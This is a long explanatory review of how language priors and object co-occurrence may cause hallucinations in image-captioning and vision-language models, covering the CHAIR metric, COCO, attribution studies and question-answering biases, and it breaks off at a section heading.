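# Language priors as a cause of hallucination, and data augmentation as a remedy

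## What a language prior is and how it can cause a hallucination

A language prior is a model's prediction of the next word, or of the answer to a question, from text alone, before it takes the image or other input into account. Researchers who work on systems that generate text from images suspect that language priors cause many hallucinations, which are outputs that the input does not support. For example, a system trained on captions that often mention surfboards with men on beaches may write "surfboard" for a photograph of a man on a beach without one. If the prior comes from the training data, changing that data should weaken it. Data augmentation changes the data by adding altered copies of training examples, made by rule or by another model.

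### Captions, questions and vision-language models

Image captioning is the task of writing a sentence or paragraph that describes an image. Many early systems detected objects and fitted their names into sentence templates. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) replaced the templates with a single neural network. One half, first trained to classify images, turns the photograph into a list of numbers. The other half starts from those numbers and writes the caption one word at a time. The network learns grammar and facts about the world from photographs paired with human captions, without anyone programming them in.

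In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives an image and a written question, such as "How many people are on the boat?", and must answer the question instead of describing the image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the task and released about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. Many of the answers are only a few words long, so a computer can score them easily.

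Most current systems do both jobs with a vision-language model, a large language model joined to an image encoder so that it takes images and text and writes text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides such a model into an encoder that turns the image into a sequence of vectors, a language model, and a connecting piece that lets the language model use the vectors. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (Lee and Hwang, 2026) describes the usual way to train one. Developers start with an existing encoder and language model, train only the connecting piece on images with captions, then train it together with the language model on questions and answers about images. The language model has therefore learned the word statistics of an enormous amount of text before it receives its first image.

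### How a model can do well without the image

Captioning models and vision-language models share one formula. Write I for the image and S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ for the words of a caption S. Vinyals and colleagues split the probability of the whole caption into one factor for each word, which in logarithms gives a sum:

log p(S | I) = log p(S₁ | I) + log p(S₂ | I, S₁) + … + log p(Sₙ | I, S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

At each step, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, conditional on the image and the words already written. A vision-language model also conditions on the user's prompt. To produce a caption, the program can draw a word from these probabilities, append it, and repeat until it draws an end marker. It can also choose the most likely word every time, or use beam search, which keeps several partial captions at each step and returns the best finished one.

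Training uses the same probabilities. For each word of a human caption, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total. The loss does not depend on how the model arrived at the probability, so a model that predicts "of" after "a plate" from the text alone does as well as one that used the photograph. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the next-word loss contains no incentive to preserve the image content in the vectors that come from the encoder. The loss contains no direct incentive, but it does create an indirect one, because a model that discards the image will do badly on the words that the text leaves open.

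Lee and Hwang measured how much that incentive varies from word to word. They used LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023, at the stage where only its connecting piece had been trained. For each word of its question-and-answer data, they computed the loss with the real image and with a blurred one, and took the difference. For "white" the difference was 3.59, meaning the real image multiplied the probability of the correct word by about 36. For "black" it was 6.08, a factor of more than 400. The image made almost no difference for "a" (0.03) and "of" (0.01). Ordinary training gives all these words equal weight, and ignoring the image barely raises the loss on a great many of them.

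Whole answers vary in the same way. On GQA and SQA, two question-answering benchmarks, the correct answer tended to be less probable with the image than without it. Because the model was only partly trained, the result is better evidence of what the questions demand than of how a finished system would behave. It does show that a dataset can contain images throughout and still give a model little reason to use them.

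### Prior, co-occurrence, hallucination, grounding

The language prior is the next-word probability without the image, p(next word | prompt, earlier words). *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap* (2026) compares the distributions with and without the image at every word, and treats a small distance between them as a sign that text dominates the prediction.

Usage of the term "language prior" varies. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (Long, Oh and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a model's *reliance* on memorised text patterns. For example, a model asked about the colour of a banana may answer "yellow" although the banana in the picture is green. This reliance is worth distinguishing from the expectation itself, because a model can have a strong expectation and still answer from the image. The paper also separates questions that nobody can answer without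 the image from questions that the text alone settles, which matters when someone tests a model by removing the image.

Much of the prior comes from co-occurrence, or how often two objects or words appear together in the training data. In *Let there be a clock on the beach*, Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021) call the systematic co-occurrence of certain objects the main cause of object hallucination in captions. They represent co-occurrence as a table of counts with one row and one column for each kind of object. Dividing a count by its row total gives the share of one object's pairings that involve the other.

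*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition of hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". It distinguishes output that contradicts the source from output that the source cannot confirm. For example, if a photograph shows a chest of drawers with no football on top, a caption that puts one there contradicts the image. A caption that mentions letters inside the drawers may be true, but the image does not support it. Both count as hallucination here. Object hallucination is the narrower case of naming an object that is not in the image.

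An output is grounded when it depends on the relevant part of the input. (In computer vision, "grounding" often means, more specifically, matching a phrase such as "the small red cup on the left" to a region of the picture, and Vo uses the word this way.) An answer can be correct without being grounded. "Yellow" is right for most photographs of bananas, even if the model ignores the photograph, so accuracy on ordinary pictures is weak evidence that a model is using them.

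### COCO and CHAIR

Much of the research relies on one collection of photographs, *Microsoft COCO*. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) gathered its 328,000 images of everyday scenes and chose 91 kinds of object to label, though the 2014 release covered only 80 of them. They wanted objects in natural surroundings, but a search for "dog" tends to return large, centred dogs. They therefore searched the photo site Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car", which returned cluttered scenes with many other objects. The average image shows 3.5 kinds of object, and only a tenth of the images show a single kind.

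For *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) paid online workers to write five captions for each training image. They told the workers to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details and use at least eight words. A model trained on these captions therefore learns what people usually mention when they describe a kitchen or a beach, as well as what is visible there.

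Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, who also stated the captioning version of the language-prior argument, built a measure of object hallucination on COCO's labels. Its name is CHAIR, and it comes in two forms:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

Lower is better in both cases. The program reduces each word of a caption to the singular and uses a list of synonyms to match it to the 80 kinds of object. It counts "player" as a person, for example, but does not count "hot dog" as a dog. An object is present if it appears in either COCO's labels or the human captions for that image. Both sources are necessary because the labels cover only dining tables, while people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables, and because people often leave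 out objects that the labels include.

Take four invented captions:

| Caption | Objects mentioned | Absent from the image |
|---|---|---|
| A man on a beach with a surfboard | person, surfboard | surfboard |
| A pizza with a knife and a fork | pizza, knife, fork | knife, fork |
| A red bus on a street | bus | none |
| A woman under an umbrella | person, umbrella | none |

Three of the eight objects are wrong, so CHAIRi is 3/8, or 37.5 per cent. Two of the four captions contain an error, so CHAIRs is 2/4, or 50 per cent. CHAIR does not count the beach, the street or the colour of the bus, because none of them is among the 80 objects. It also does not penalise omission, so "a person outdoors" can never score worse than a full description of the same photograph. CHAIR records only that an error occurred, so finding out whether a language prior caused it takes a different kind of test.

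### The surfboard and the clock

Biten and colleagues open with a photograph of a man on a beach with a clock. One standard captioning model described it as "A man on a beach with a surfboard", and another said the man had a frisbee. A hypothetical numerical example shows how a prior could cause such an error even in a model that uses the image well.

Suppose the model has written "a man on a beach with a" and must choose the next word. From the text alone, "surfboard" has a probability of 0.60 and "clock" 0.01. The image favours the clock by 20 to 1, in the sense that a picture like this one is 20 times as likely if the object is a clock. Bayes' rule multiplies the two sets of odds:

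surfboard : clock = (0.60 ÷ 0.01) × (1 ÷ 20) = 60 × 0.05 = 3

"Surfboard" is still three times as likely as "clock", despite strong evidence from the image. If the text had favoured neither word, "clock" would have been 20 times as likely as "surfboard". The output also depends on how the program chooses words. If these were the only two candidates, a program that samples words in proportion to their probabilities would write "clock" one time in four, while a program that always picks the most likely word would never write it.

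*HalLoc* (2025) uses a similar comparison, defining a hallucination as coming from a language prior when the wrong answer is more probable than the right one given the question alone. The surfboard easily meets this condition. But meeting it does not prove that the prior caused the error, because the wrong answer can also be the more probable one based on the image.

In practice, a neural network computes a single set of probabilities from everything it receives, rather than keeping a prior and an image score separate and multiplying them. The text and the image also overlap as evidence. The word "beach" presumably came from the image, so the text so far already carries visual information, and any mistake in that text carries forward into later predictions.

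Even in the idealised case, a preference for "surfboard" is not necessarily a fault. If surfboards outnumber clocks by 60 to 1 in photographs of men on beaches, and the visual evidence favours a clock by only 20 to 1, then "surfboard" is the better guess, because three out of four photographs that look like this one contain a surfboard. Lin and colleagues built COCO partly to encourage this kind of reasoning, since many objects are too small or too ambiguous in appearance to identify without context.

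A model relies too much on its prior when the prior does not fit the pictures it is given, such as a collection where clocks on beaches are common, or when it gives the image too little weight. Suppose the clock is large and sharp, and the visual evidence favours "clock" over "surfboard" by 1,000 to 1. Combining this correctly with the prior favours "clock" by about 17 to 1. A model that counts only half of the visual evidence on a logarithmic scale, which reduces 1,000 to about 32, will still write "surfboard", by nearly 2 to 1. A training method may correct the prior without correcting the weight given to the image, or the reverse.

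### What altered training data can change, and what it can cost

Data augmentation is meant to even out the 60 to 1 ratio. Biten and colleagues expected that models would hallucinate less if every object appeared with every other about equally often, so they swapped objects in the training captions. For example, "a person is playing with a dog" might become "a fork is playing with a dog". They made the same swap in the list of object names that the model received as part of its input. Without this second change, the model would have been learning to name objects that its input did not support.

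A counterfactual example is a more thorough alteration. It changes one thing in a training or test example so that the correct output changes too. In the beach example, a clock would replace the surfboard in the photograph, and the word "clock" would replace "surfboard" in the caption.

Such data could move the prior towards even odds and strengthen the incentive, during training, to use the image. Suppose "surfboard" and "clock" are the only possibilities and occur at 60 to 1. A model that ignores the image then has an average loss of about 0.08 on that word, so using the image can reduce the loss by at most 0.08. At even odds, the same model has an average loss of 0.69, so using the image can reduce the loss by about eight times as much on a word that the text alone used to predict well.

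The cost appears when the usual pairing is the true one. Suppose that the visual evidence points to the right object 20 times out of 21, always with the same strength of 20 to 1. A model with the old prior will then always write "surfboard", because 60 outweighs 20, while a model with an even prior will follow the image. Among 610 photographs, the expected numbers of errors are these:

| Test photographs | Prior of 60 to 1 | Even prior |
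|---|---|---|
| 600 surfboards, 10 clocks | 10 wrong | 29 wrong |
| 305 surfboards, 305 clocks | 305 wrong | 29 wrong |

The upper row is an in-domain test, whose pictures follow the statistics of the training data, and the lower row is an out-of-distribution test, whose pictures deliberately depart from them. Evening out the prior nearly triples the errors in the in-domain test and removes nine-tenths of them in the out-of-distribution test, though the model recognises objects just as well as before. A reported improvement therefore depends heavily on which kind of test the researchers chose. The trade-off shrinks as the model's vision improves. With visual evidence that is right 100 times out of 101, a model that follows the image makes about six errors in either collection, fewer than any figure in the table.

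### The main rival: the model misrecognises the image

A model may also write "surfboard" because its encoder represented the clock as something like a surfboard. The visual evidence then favours the wrong word, and the error would remain even if the language prior favoured neither word. *Watch Closely* (2025) names limited visual perception and excessive reliance on language priors as the two main causes of object hallucination, and notes that encoders may struggle with things that take up little of the picture. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the choice of encoder changes which hallucinations occur. A model with an encoder trained specifically to read text hallucinated markedly less on tasks that involve text in images than on other tasks, a difference that is hard to explain by word statistics.

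*NoLan* (2026), by contrast, tested LLaVA-1.5's image encoder separately on cases where the full model had wrongly answered questions of the form "Is there an elephant in the image?" The encoder could detect whether the object was present with high accuracy, so it does not explain most of these errors. This does not establish that a language prior caused them, because information can also be lost in the component that connects the encoder to the language model, or the language model may make poor use of the information it receives.

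The two causes often act together. If the man in the earlier example carries the clock further from the camera, so that the visual evidence for "clock" drops from 100:1 to 20:1, a prior of 60:1 for "surfboard" now outweighs it, and the caption changes from "clock" to "surfboard". Either a sharper view or an even prior would have prevented the error, so it can't be attributed to just one of the two causes.

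Some recent tests divide the causes of hallucination more finely. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) separates failures of perception and learned co-occurrence from false presuppositions in the user's instruction, as when someone asks what colour a man's surfboard is and the image shows no surfboard. *VTK-Bench* (2026) distinguishes language priors from a bias towards text as a type of input, since hallucinations that look the same can have very different causes. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because there is no particular reason to expect that balancing the pairs of objects in training captions will stop a model from going along with a misleading question.

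### Four predictions

The language-prior explanation makes four predictions that experiments can check.

1. Errors should match the guesses of a text-only model. Give such a model the words "a man on a beach with a", and its favourite continuation should be the wrong word that the captioning model wrote. A match is suggestive, but an image recogniser trained on the same photographs may have learned to associate sand and sea with surfboards directly from the pixels, and would then make the same mistake.

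2. Errors should rise when the usual pairings change, for instance when the test photographs put clocks on beaches and surfboards in kitchens. For a fair comparison the objects must be as easy to see as before. Otherwise a rise in errors may mean only that the new pictures are harder.

3. Outputs should stay the same when someone removes the image, or alters it in the respect that the question is about. This bears directly on grounding, provided that the question really requires the image. An answer that survives a small edit may mean only that the encoder missed the edit. Removing the whole image gets round that problem, at the price of putting the model in a situation that it may seldom have met in training.

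4. Changing the pairings in training should lower errors. Here the experimenter intervenes on the supposed cause, which makes a positive result more informative than any correlation. But altered data usually arrives with other changes, such as extra rounds of training or additional information in the input, and any of these might reduce hallucination without the new pairings. The comparison that counts is with a model that received all the same extras and kept the original pairings.

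## Evidence from image captioning

In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues tested the language-prior explanation by comparing the wrong words in machine-written captions with the predictions of two simpler models, one given only the photograph and the other given only the preceding words.

The captioning models studied date from 2015 to 2018. Each joins an image encoder to an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary of it. On the standard COCO test photographs, between 7.4 and 17.7 per cent of captions named at least one object that was not in the picture, depending on the model.

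### Image consistency and language consistency

Write w for an object word in a caption and I for the photograph. The two scores are:

image consistency = P(w | I)

language consistency = 1 ÷ R(w)

P(w | I) comes from an image classifier that uses the same visual features as the captioning models and gives each of the 80 COCO objects a probability of being in the photograph. R(w) is the word's rank among the predictions of an LSTM trained on COCO captions without the photographs.

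In the paper's example, a captioning model wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for an image with no fork. The classifier's top predictions were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The text-only model, given every word up to the last, ranked "fork" first, "spoon" second and "bowl" third, which gives them language consistencies of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The error therefore seems to come from the preceding words rather than the image. If a model had wrongly written "bowl", which is on both lists, the two scores could not have distinguished between these causes.

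A rank also doesn't show how strongly the text-only model prefers a word. "Fork" gets a rank of 1 whether the model gives it a probability of 0.90 or one only slightly higher than that of "spoon".

A more serious problem is that the paper describes both scores as averages over all the COCO objects in a caption, but interprets them as measures of the errors. If the averages include correct objects, image consistency will fall whenever errors become more common, even if the kind of error stays the same. Suppose the classifier gives every correct object 0.8 and every wrong one 0.2. The average is then 0.755 for a captioning model with 7.5 per cent wrong objects, and 0.693 for one with 17.8 per cent.

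### Taking one captioning model apart

Captioning models differ in many ways at once, so Rohrbach and colleagues removed parts of a single design, TopDown, one after another. The full model receives a grid of features, one set for each area of the photograph, and an attention mechanism weights the areas anew for each word. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Version | Change | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
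|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | None | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| No attention | All areas count equally | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| No spatial features | The model receives one ready-made average for the whole photograph | 25.7 | 17.8 |
| Single layer | One LSTM instead of two | 25.7 | 18.2 |
| Image at the start only | The model receives the image features once, before the first word | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Removing attention raised CHAIRs by 3.4 points, and removing the spatial features, which encode where things are, raised it by another 11.5. Most of the benefit that people had credited to attention therefore came from access to spatial features.

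As hallucination increased across the versions, their errors tended to shift from those the image classifier also favoured to those the text-only model favoured. The paper plots the consistency scores but does not give their numerical values.

This is the paper's main evidence for the language-prior explanation, and it is suggestive, but it is a correlation across five variants of one model. All five learned from the same captions, so the co-occurrence of words stayed the same while the amount of information each variant could get from the photograph changed. The results fit the surfboard example, in which an unchanged prior determined the word because the visual evidence was weaker. They show that poor vision leads to errors that look like guesses from text. The experiment doesn't test whether a weaker prior would have prevented those errors, which would require changing the captions and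 keeping the vision the same.

In the table, the version that received the image features only once hallucinated slightly less than the version that received them at every word (23.6 against 25.7). Two separately designed models showed the same pattern, with 15.4 for FC, which receives the image once, and 17.7 for LRCN, which receives it at every word. This does not fit well with the simplest version of the explanation. If a model falls back on its language prior because it loses information about the image, supplying the features repeatedly should reduce hallucination. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that models without spatial features may overfit to the visual input when they receive it repeatedly.

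They also followed the FC model through its training. Early on, its errors resembled the text-only model's guesses, and by the end they resembled the image classifier's. They conclude that models learn to write fluent sentences before they learn to use the image. That order makes sense because the model is trained to predict the next word, and learning common phrases quickly lowers the loss on nearly every caption. This comparison usefully holds the design fixed, but they report it for only one model, and that model's use of the image improved over the same period.

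### Unfamiliar pairings and unfamiliar objects

In 2018, Jiasen Lu and colleagues rearranged the COCO dataset to test captioning models on unfamiliar pairs of objects. In their version, called the Robust split, the pairs of objects in the test captions never appear together in the training captions. For example, a model might learn "cat" and "suitcase" from separate photographs, then be tested on a photograph of a cat in a suitcase.

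| Model | CHAIRs, standard split | CHAIRs, Robust split |
|---|---|---|
| FC | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| Att2In (with attention) | 10.8 | 14.1 |
| TopDown (with attention) | 8.4 | 11.3 |

Figures are comparable only within a table, since TopDown scored 10.8 in the earlier series and 8.4 here. Each of the three models' hallucination rates was about a third higher on the Robust split. The rate for a fourth model, Neural Baby Talk, fell from 7.4 to 6.2, but its object detector had trained on images from the Robust split, so its result is weak evidence about new pairings.

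The explanation predicts this rise, but the comparison is less controlled than it looks. The two columns involve different training sets and test photographs, and nobody checked that the objects were equally easy to see in both. TopDown's captions also became worse overall, with its score on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, falling from 107.6 to 89.8. A visual recogniser that has learned to use one object as a clue to another would also make more errors when the pairings change.

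The consistency scores do not settle whether language priors cause hallucination. On the Robust split, image consistency was lower than on the standard split, and language consistency was similar across all the TopDown variants. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that this is because every model relies heavily on language. They may be right, but a score that hardly differs between variants cannot explain why some hallucinate more than others. The relationship seen in the earlier series is therefore mostly absent on the Robust split, where language priors should matter most.

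They also trained models on data without certain objects, then tested them on photographs that included those objects. TopDown's CHAIRs rose from 8.4 to 12.1. A model that has never learned the word for an object must leave it out or call it something else. It might name a lookalike, which would be a visual confusion, or an object that usually appears in such scenes, which would be closer to a language prior. CHAIR counts both errors, so this result supports neither cause over the other.

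### Training for a higher caption score

The models above learned by predicting the next word of human captions. Researchers often added a second stage, called self-critical training, in which the model writes whole captions and training favours those with a higher score on CIDEr, the standard measure of similarity to human captions. This stage raised TopDown's CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but it also raised its CHAIRs, the share of captions that name an object not in the image, from 8.4% to 13.6%.

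This did not happen to every model. CHAIRs rose from 10.8 to 12.2 for Att2In and from 8.3 to 10.4 for a version of TopDown that uses proposed object regions. It stayed at 17.7 for LRCN and fell from 15.4 to 14.4 for FC.

Rohrbach and colleagues suspect that CIDEr penalises wrong objects too lightly. A caption with enough of the expected words can score well even if it includes an invented object. For a photograph of a woman on a mobile phone, one model's caption falsely added that she was sitting on a bench and scored 0.87, while another's said only that she was talking on a phone and scored 0.54. *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2023) cites two other papers with the same finding about standard caption measures. When Rohrbach and colleagues asked online workers to rate captions, combining CIDEr with a score for the absence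 of hallucination raised its correlation with the ratings from 0.28 to 0.32.

By contrast, adversarial training reduced hallucination. In this method, a second network is trained to distinguish machine captions from human ones, and the captioning model is trained to produce captions that the second network classifies as human. One model's CHAIRs fell from 10.7 to 8.2, but its CIDEr score also dropped, from 100.4 to 79.3. Hallucination may have fallen because invented objects make machine captions easy to identify.

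These results matter for data augmentation because the photographs and human captions stayed the same, so co-occurrence in the data cannot explain the rise from 8.4 to 13.6. The training objective must have changed how the model used what it had learned, perhaps by rewarding it for adding objects that people often mention when describing such scenes.

### The words before the wrong word

Hallucinated objects appeared late in the sentence, at the sixth word on average in captions of about nine words. Rohrbach and colleagues took this as a sign that earlier words may trigger the error. But English captions tend to put secondary objects at the end ("with a fork", "on a table"), so this average should be compared with the average for correct objects, which the paper does not give. *IKOD* (2025) made that comparison within captions by eight newer models and found that hallucinated objects did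 come later than correct ones.

Models often wrote a false "table" after "sitting" or "top", a false "sink" after "kitchen", and a false "bed" after "laying". They also tended to hallucinate a laptop when the photograph contained a cat, and a chair when it contained a dog. Furniture made up between 20 and 50 per cent of all hallucinated objects, depending on the model. However, models write "table" very often, and a word that appears in many captions can account for many errors even if it is usually right.

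In most of these cases the scene itself could have suggested the wrong object, since kitchens look like places with sinks. But for a photograph of two cats in a bathroom, both TopDown and Neural Baby Talk wrote "A couple of cats laying on top of a bed." The phrase "laying on top of a" suggests a bed even though the bathroom does not. Unlike most of the paper's evidence, this example distinguishes associations between words from associations between scenes and objects.

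To measure how a wrong word affects the rest of a caption, Rohrbach and colleagues built a second version of TopDown that could not name absent objects. Whenever the model was about to name one, they set that word's probability close to zero so that it chose another word. Both versions always took the most likely word, so their captions were identical up to the first hallucination. The words after it differed 47.3 per cent of the time. In some captions one false object led to another, as when a false "cat" led to a "chair" or a false "dog" to a "frisbee".

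This experiment changes the text while holding the photograph and the model fixed, so it gives causal evidence that earlier words influence later ones. It does not show that the influence is harmful. Replacing a correct "dog" with "puppy" might also change the rest of a sentence, and "differed" includes cases where both continuations are acceptable. A count of how many later hallucinations disappeared when the first was removed would be more informative.

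### Tracing wrong words back to the image

The consistency scores compare a captioning model with two outside models. Later researchers looked inside the captioning model and asked which parts of its input had produced a wrong word. Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Explain and Improve*, adapted a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the score of the chosen word and works backwards through the network, dividing the score at each step among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

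relevance passed to an input = relevance of the unit × (contribution of the input ÷ sum of all contributions)

If a unit with a relevance of 2 received contributions of +3 and −1, it passes back +3 and −1. At the end, every pixel and every earlier word has a positive score if it supported the chosen word and a negative score if it counted against it. To check the method, the researchers covered the highest-scoring image patches, and the model dropped the chosen word more often than when they covered random patches. Deleting the three highest-scoring earlier words also lowered the chosen word's probability more than deleting three at random.

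Of the six hallucinated words that the paper illustrates, five had mostly negative scores in the image. The model wrote these words even though the image was evidence against them, as we would expect if the errors came from a language prior. The sixth was plainly a visual error, since the model mistook a yellow frisbee for a banana and the frisbee's pixels supported the wrong word.

The pattern is much weaker across many captions. Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested whether image scores could separate 1,027 correct from 715 hallucinated uses of common object words in captions for Flickr30K, a smaller photograph collection than COCO, chosen because its vocabulary is more unbalanced. Their best measure put a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one hallucinated word in the right order about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Many hallucinated words must therefore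 have had about as much support from the image as correct ones. The method also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it misses any effect that earlier words had by directing attention to the wrong place.

The same paper used the scores as a remedy. During one extra round of training, the researchers strengthened the features that supported each word and weakened those that opposed it, then compared the result with an ordinary extra round. Precision on common object words improved in all eight comparisons on Flickr30K, by 0.5 to 4.3 points, and in five of eight on COCO. The amount of extra training was the same in both cases, so the reweighting caused the difference, but the gains are small.

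In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted hallucinations by cause. They had the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 COCO images. For each hallucinated object, they covered the image patches that had received the most attention and generated the description again. If the new description no longer mentioned the object, they classed the error as visual uncertainty, as when the model mistook a round, ceramic-looking patch for a bowl. If the object was still mentioned, they classed the error as a contextual prior, as when the model reported a microwave in a kitchen that had none. Visual errors outnumbered prior-driven ones by about two to one.

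That ratio is the closest available to a direct estimate of how much language priors contribute to captioning errors, but it is rough. A word can disappear because the new description diverged after an unrelated change, and the 47.3 per cent result suggests that this happens easily. A word can also persist for visual reasons, because the rest of the kitchen still suggests a microwave. Covering the same number of patches at random would show how often words disappear by accident.

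Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, searched for the smallest part of a photograph whose removal would correct a wrong answer about whether an object was present. They tested LLaVA-1.5 and two newer model families, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5. Removing a small region was often enough. LLaVA-1.5's false report of a snowboard depended on a surfboard, and InternVL3.5 recognised a spoon once the fork partly covering it was removed. These errors clearly depend on the image. However, a search through many regions will sometimes find one whose removal flips a borderline answer, whatever made it borderline. A model with a strong prior and ambiguous visual evidence would be easy to flip this way.

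The amount of attention a model pays to the image is a poor guide to why it hallucinates. When Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, compared words at the same position in a description, the hallucinated words received as much image attention as the correct ones, or more. Many researchers have assumed that hallucinated words receive less, and in raw averages for LLaVA-1.5 they do, but attention to the image falls as a description gets longer, and hallucinated words come later. The distribution of the attention may be more informative than the amount. In three vision-language models, *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) found that attention for hallucinated words was spread thinly and that the words matched no image patch well.

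More detailed tracing has helped only a little. In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) traced the computation inside Google's Gemma 3 using simplified copies of its layers. From the shape of the resulting pathways, they could rank a correct and a hallucinated response correctly 68 per cent of the time, in a sample of 150. Hallucinated responses drew on slightly more nearby context, which is compatible with reliance on recent text.

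### Newer versions of the language-consistency test

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) provide the closest modern equivalent of language consistency in *Visual Description Grounding Reduces Hallucinations and Boosts Reasoning in LVLMs*. They give the instruction and the response so far, without the image, to the language model from which the vision-language model was built. If that model's top choice is the hallucinated word, they call the error a language hallucination. They divide the other hallucinations into three groups: phrases that also appear in similar training responses, false relations between objects, and wrong objects, which they attribute to vision.

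This design assesses each error separately, so correct objects cannot distort an average. It also uses the model's actual starting point rather than a substitute trained on captions. However, an error counts as a language hallucination only if the text-only model ranked the wrong word first. A wrong word ranked second, as "spoon" was after "broccoli and a", would be classified as something else. The "vision" category consists largely of errors left over from the other categories, and includes some that nobody has traced to the image.

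Ghosh and colleagues applied the test to six vision-language models. On descriptions of everyday scenes, newer models made fewer language and vision errors but improved less on the other two kinds. Methods that adjust word probabilities during writing worked best on language hallucinations, and a method that checks the text against object detectors worked best on visual ones. This pattern is some evidence that the categories reflect real differences, but it partly follows from how the methods and categories are defined. One of the probability-adjusting methods penalises words that remain likely when the photograph is distorted, and a word that the text-only model ranks first is very likely to be one of them.

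Two other comparisons with text-only predictions support the same conclusion. *NoLan* found that, on yes-or-no questions about objects, LLaVA-1.5's predictions with and without the image differed greatly when it answered correctly and hardly at all when it hallucinated. *Revisit What You See* (2025) examined 190 points in 500 captions where a model had named an absent object, and found that objects actually in the photograph were often among the model's most probable words at those points. Over the captions as a whole, the model gave real objects more probability than hallucinated ones when it had the image and less when it did not, so the image favored the real objects, but not strongly enough to prevent these errors.

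Co-occurrence counts are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) reports that 98 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's hallucinated objects co-occur with a correct object from the same response. Almost any two household objects appear together in some photographs, so this figure would be high whatever caused the hallucinations. Stronger evidence is that 67.9 per cent were among the five objects that most often co-occur with a correct object. But correct objects also often co-occur with one another, so this figure needs to be compared with the same count for correct objects.

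In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5 write 500 image descriptions, then asked it whether each object it had mentioned was in the image. It answered "no" for about 10 per cent of the objects. In those cases, its answer usually agreed better with a set of separate object detectors than its description had. For these objects, at least, the model could extract the right information from the image but still wrote the wrong word, so a failure of vision is not enough to explain the error. When the model answers "yes" about a hallucinated object, the test cannot show whether a failure of vision caused the hallucination, because the model may have made a visual mistake or the question may have suggested that answer.

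## Evidence from visual question answering

Visual question answering allows a sharper test of language priors than captioning, because a researcher can keep the question fixed and change only the image. A captioning model generates its own text, so its captions for two photographs soon diverge, and it becomes hard to tell whether the image or the earlier text caused a later word. A model that answers a question without receiving the image must give the same answer for both photographs, so it gets at least one wrong if the correct answers differ.

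Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, ran an early version of this test. They took 263 questions, such as "How many zebras?", each of which people had asked about at least 25 images, and counted how often a model gave the same answer for at least half of a question's images. A simple model, which combined one summary of the whole image with one of the question, did so on 56 per cent of the questions. Two models with attention did so on 42 and 40 per cent.

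Repeating an answer can be correct. People asked "What covers the ground?" only about photographs with snow on the ground, so "snow" was right every time. When the models repeated an answer for just over half the images, they were more accurate than on the dataset as a whole (56 against 54 per cent for the simple model, and 73 against 60 for the best one). The paper concludes that this behaviour is in some sense "correct", given the data and the training objective. A test needs images that change the correct answer to the same question in order to distinguish a good guess from neglect of the image.

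### Regularities in the questions

The original VQA dataset made guessing easy. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41 per cent of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39 per cent of those beginning "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", a program that always answers "yes" scores 87 per cent without the image or the rest of the question. (Ten people answered each question. A model's answer earns full credit if at least three of them gave it, and partial credit if one or two did.)

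These regularities arose partly because the workers who wrote the questions were looking at the image. People rarely ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" unless there is one. The effect can also favour "no". In *Yin and Yang*, Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) studied the dataset's clip-art scenes and found that always answering "no" scored 98 per cent on questions beginning "are there leaves on". People asked about leaves when the tree was bare, but not in the many other scenes with trees in full leaf. A model that learns to answer "no" has therefore learned what people ask about rather than what trees look like.

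A comparison with human guessing supports the same conclusion. *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering* (2016) reports that people were right 33 per cent of the time without the image and 78 per cent with it. Goyal and colleagues' question-only network scored 48 per cent. The 33 and 48 per cent figures come from different samples, but the network's advantage was that it had trained on the answers to hundreds of thousands of similar questions, since it presumably knew no more about the world than people do.

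### Pairing each question with a second image

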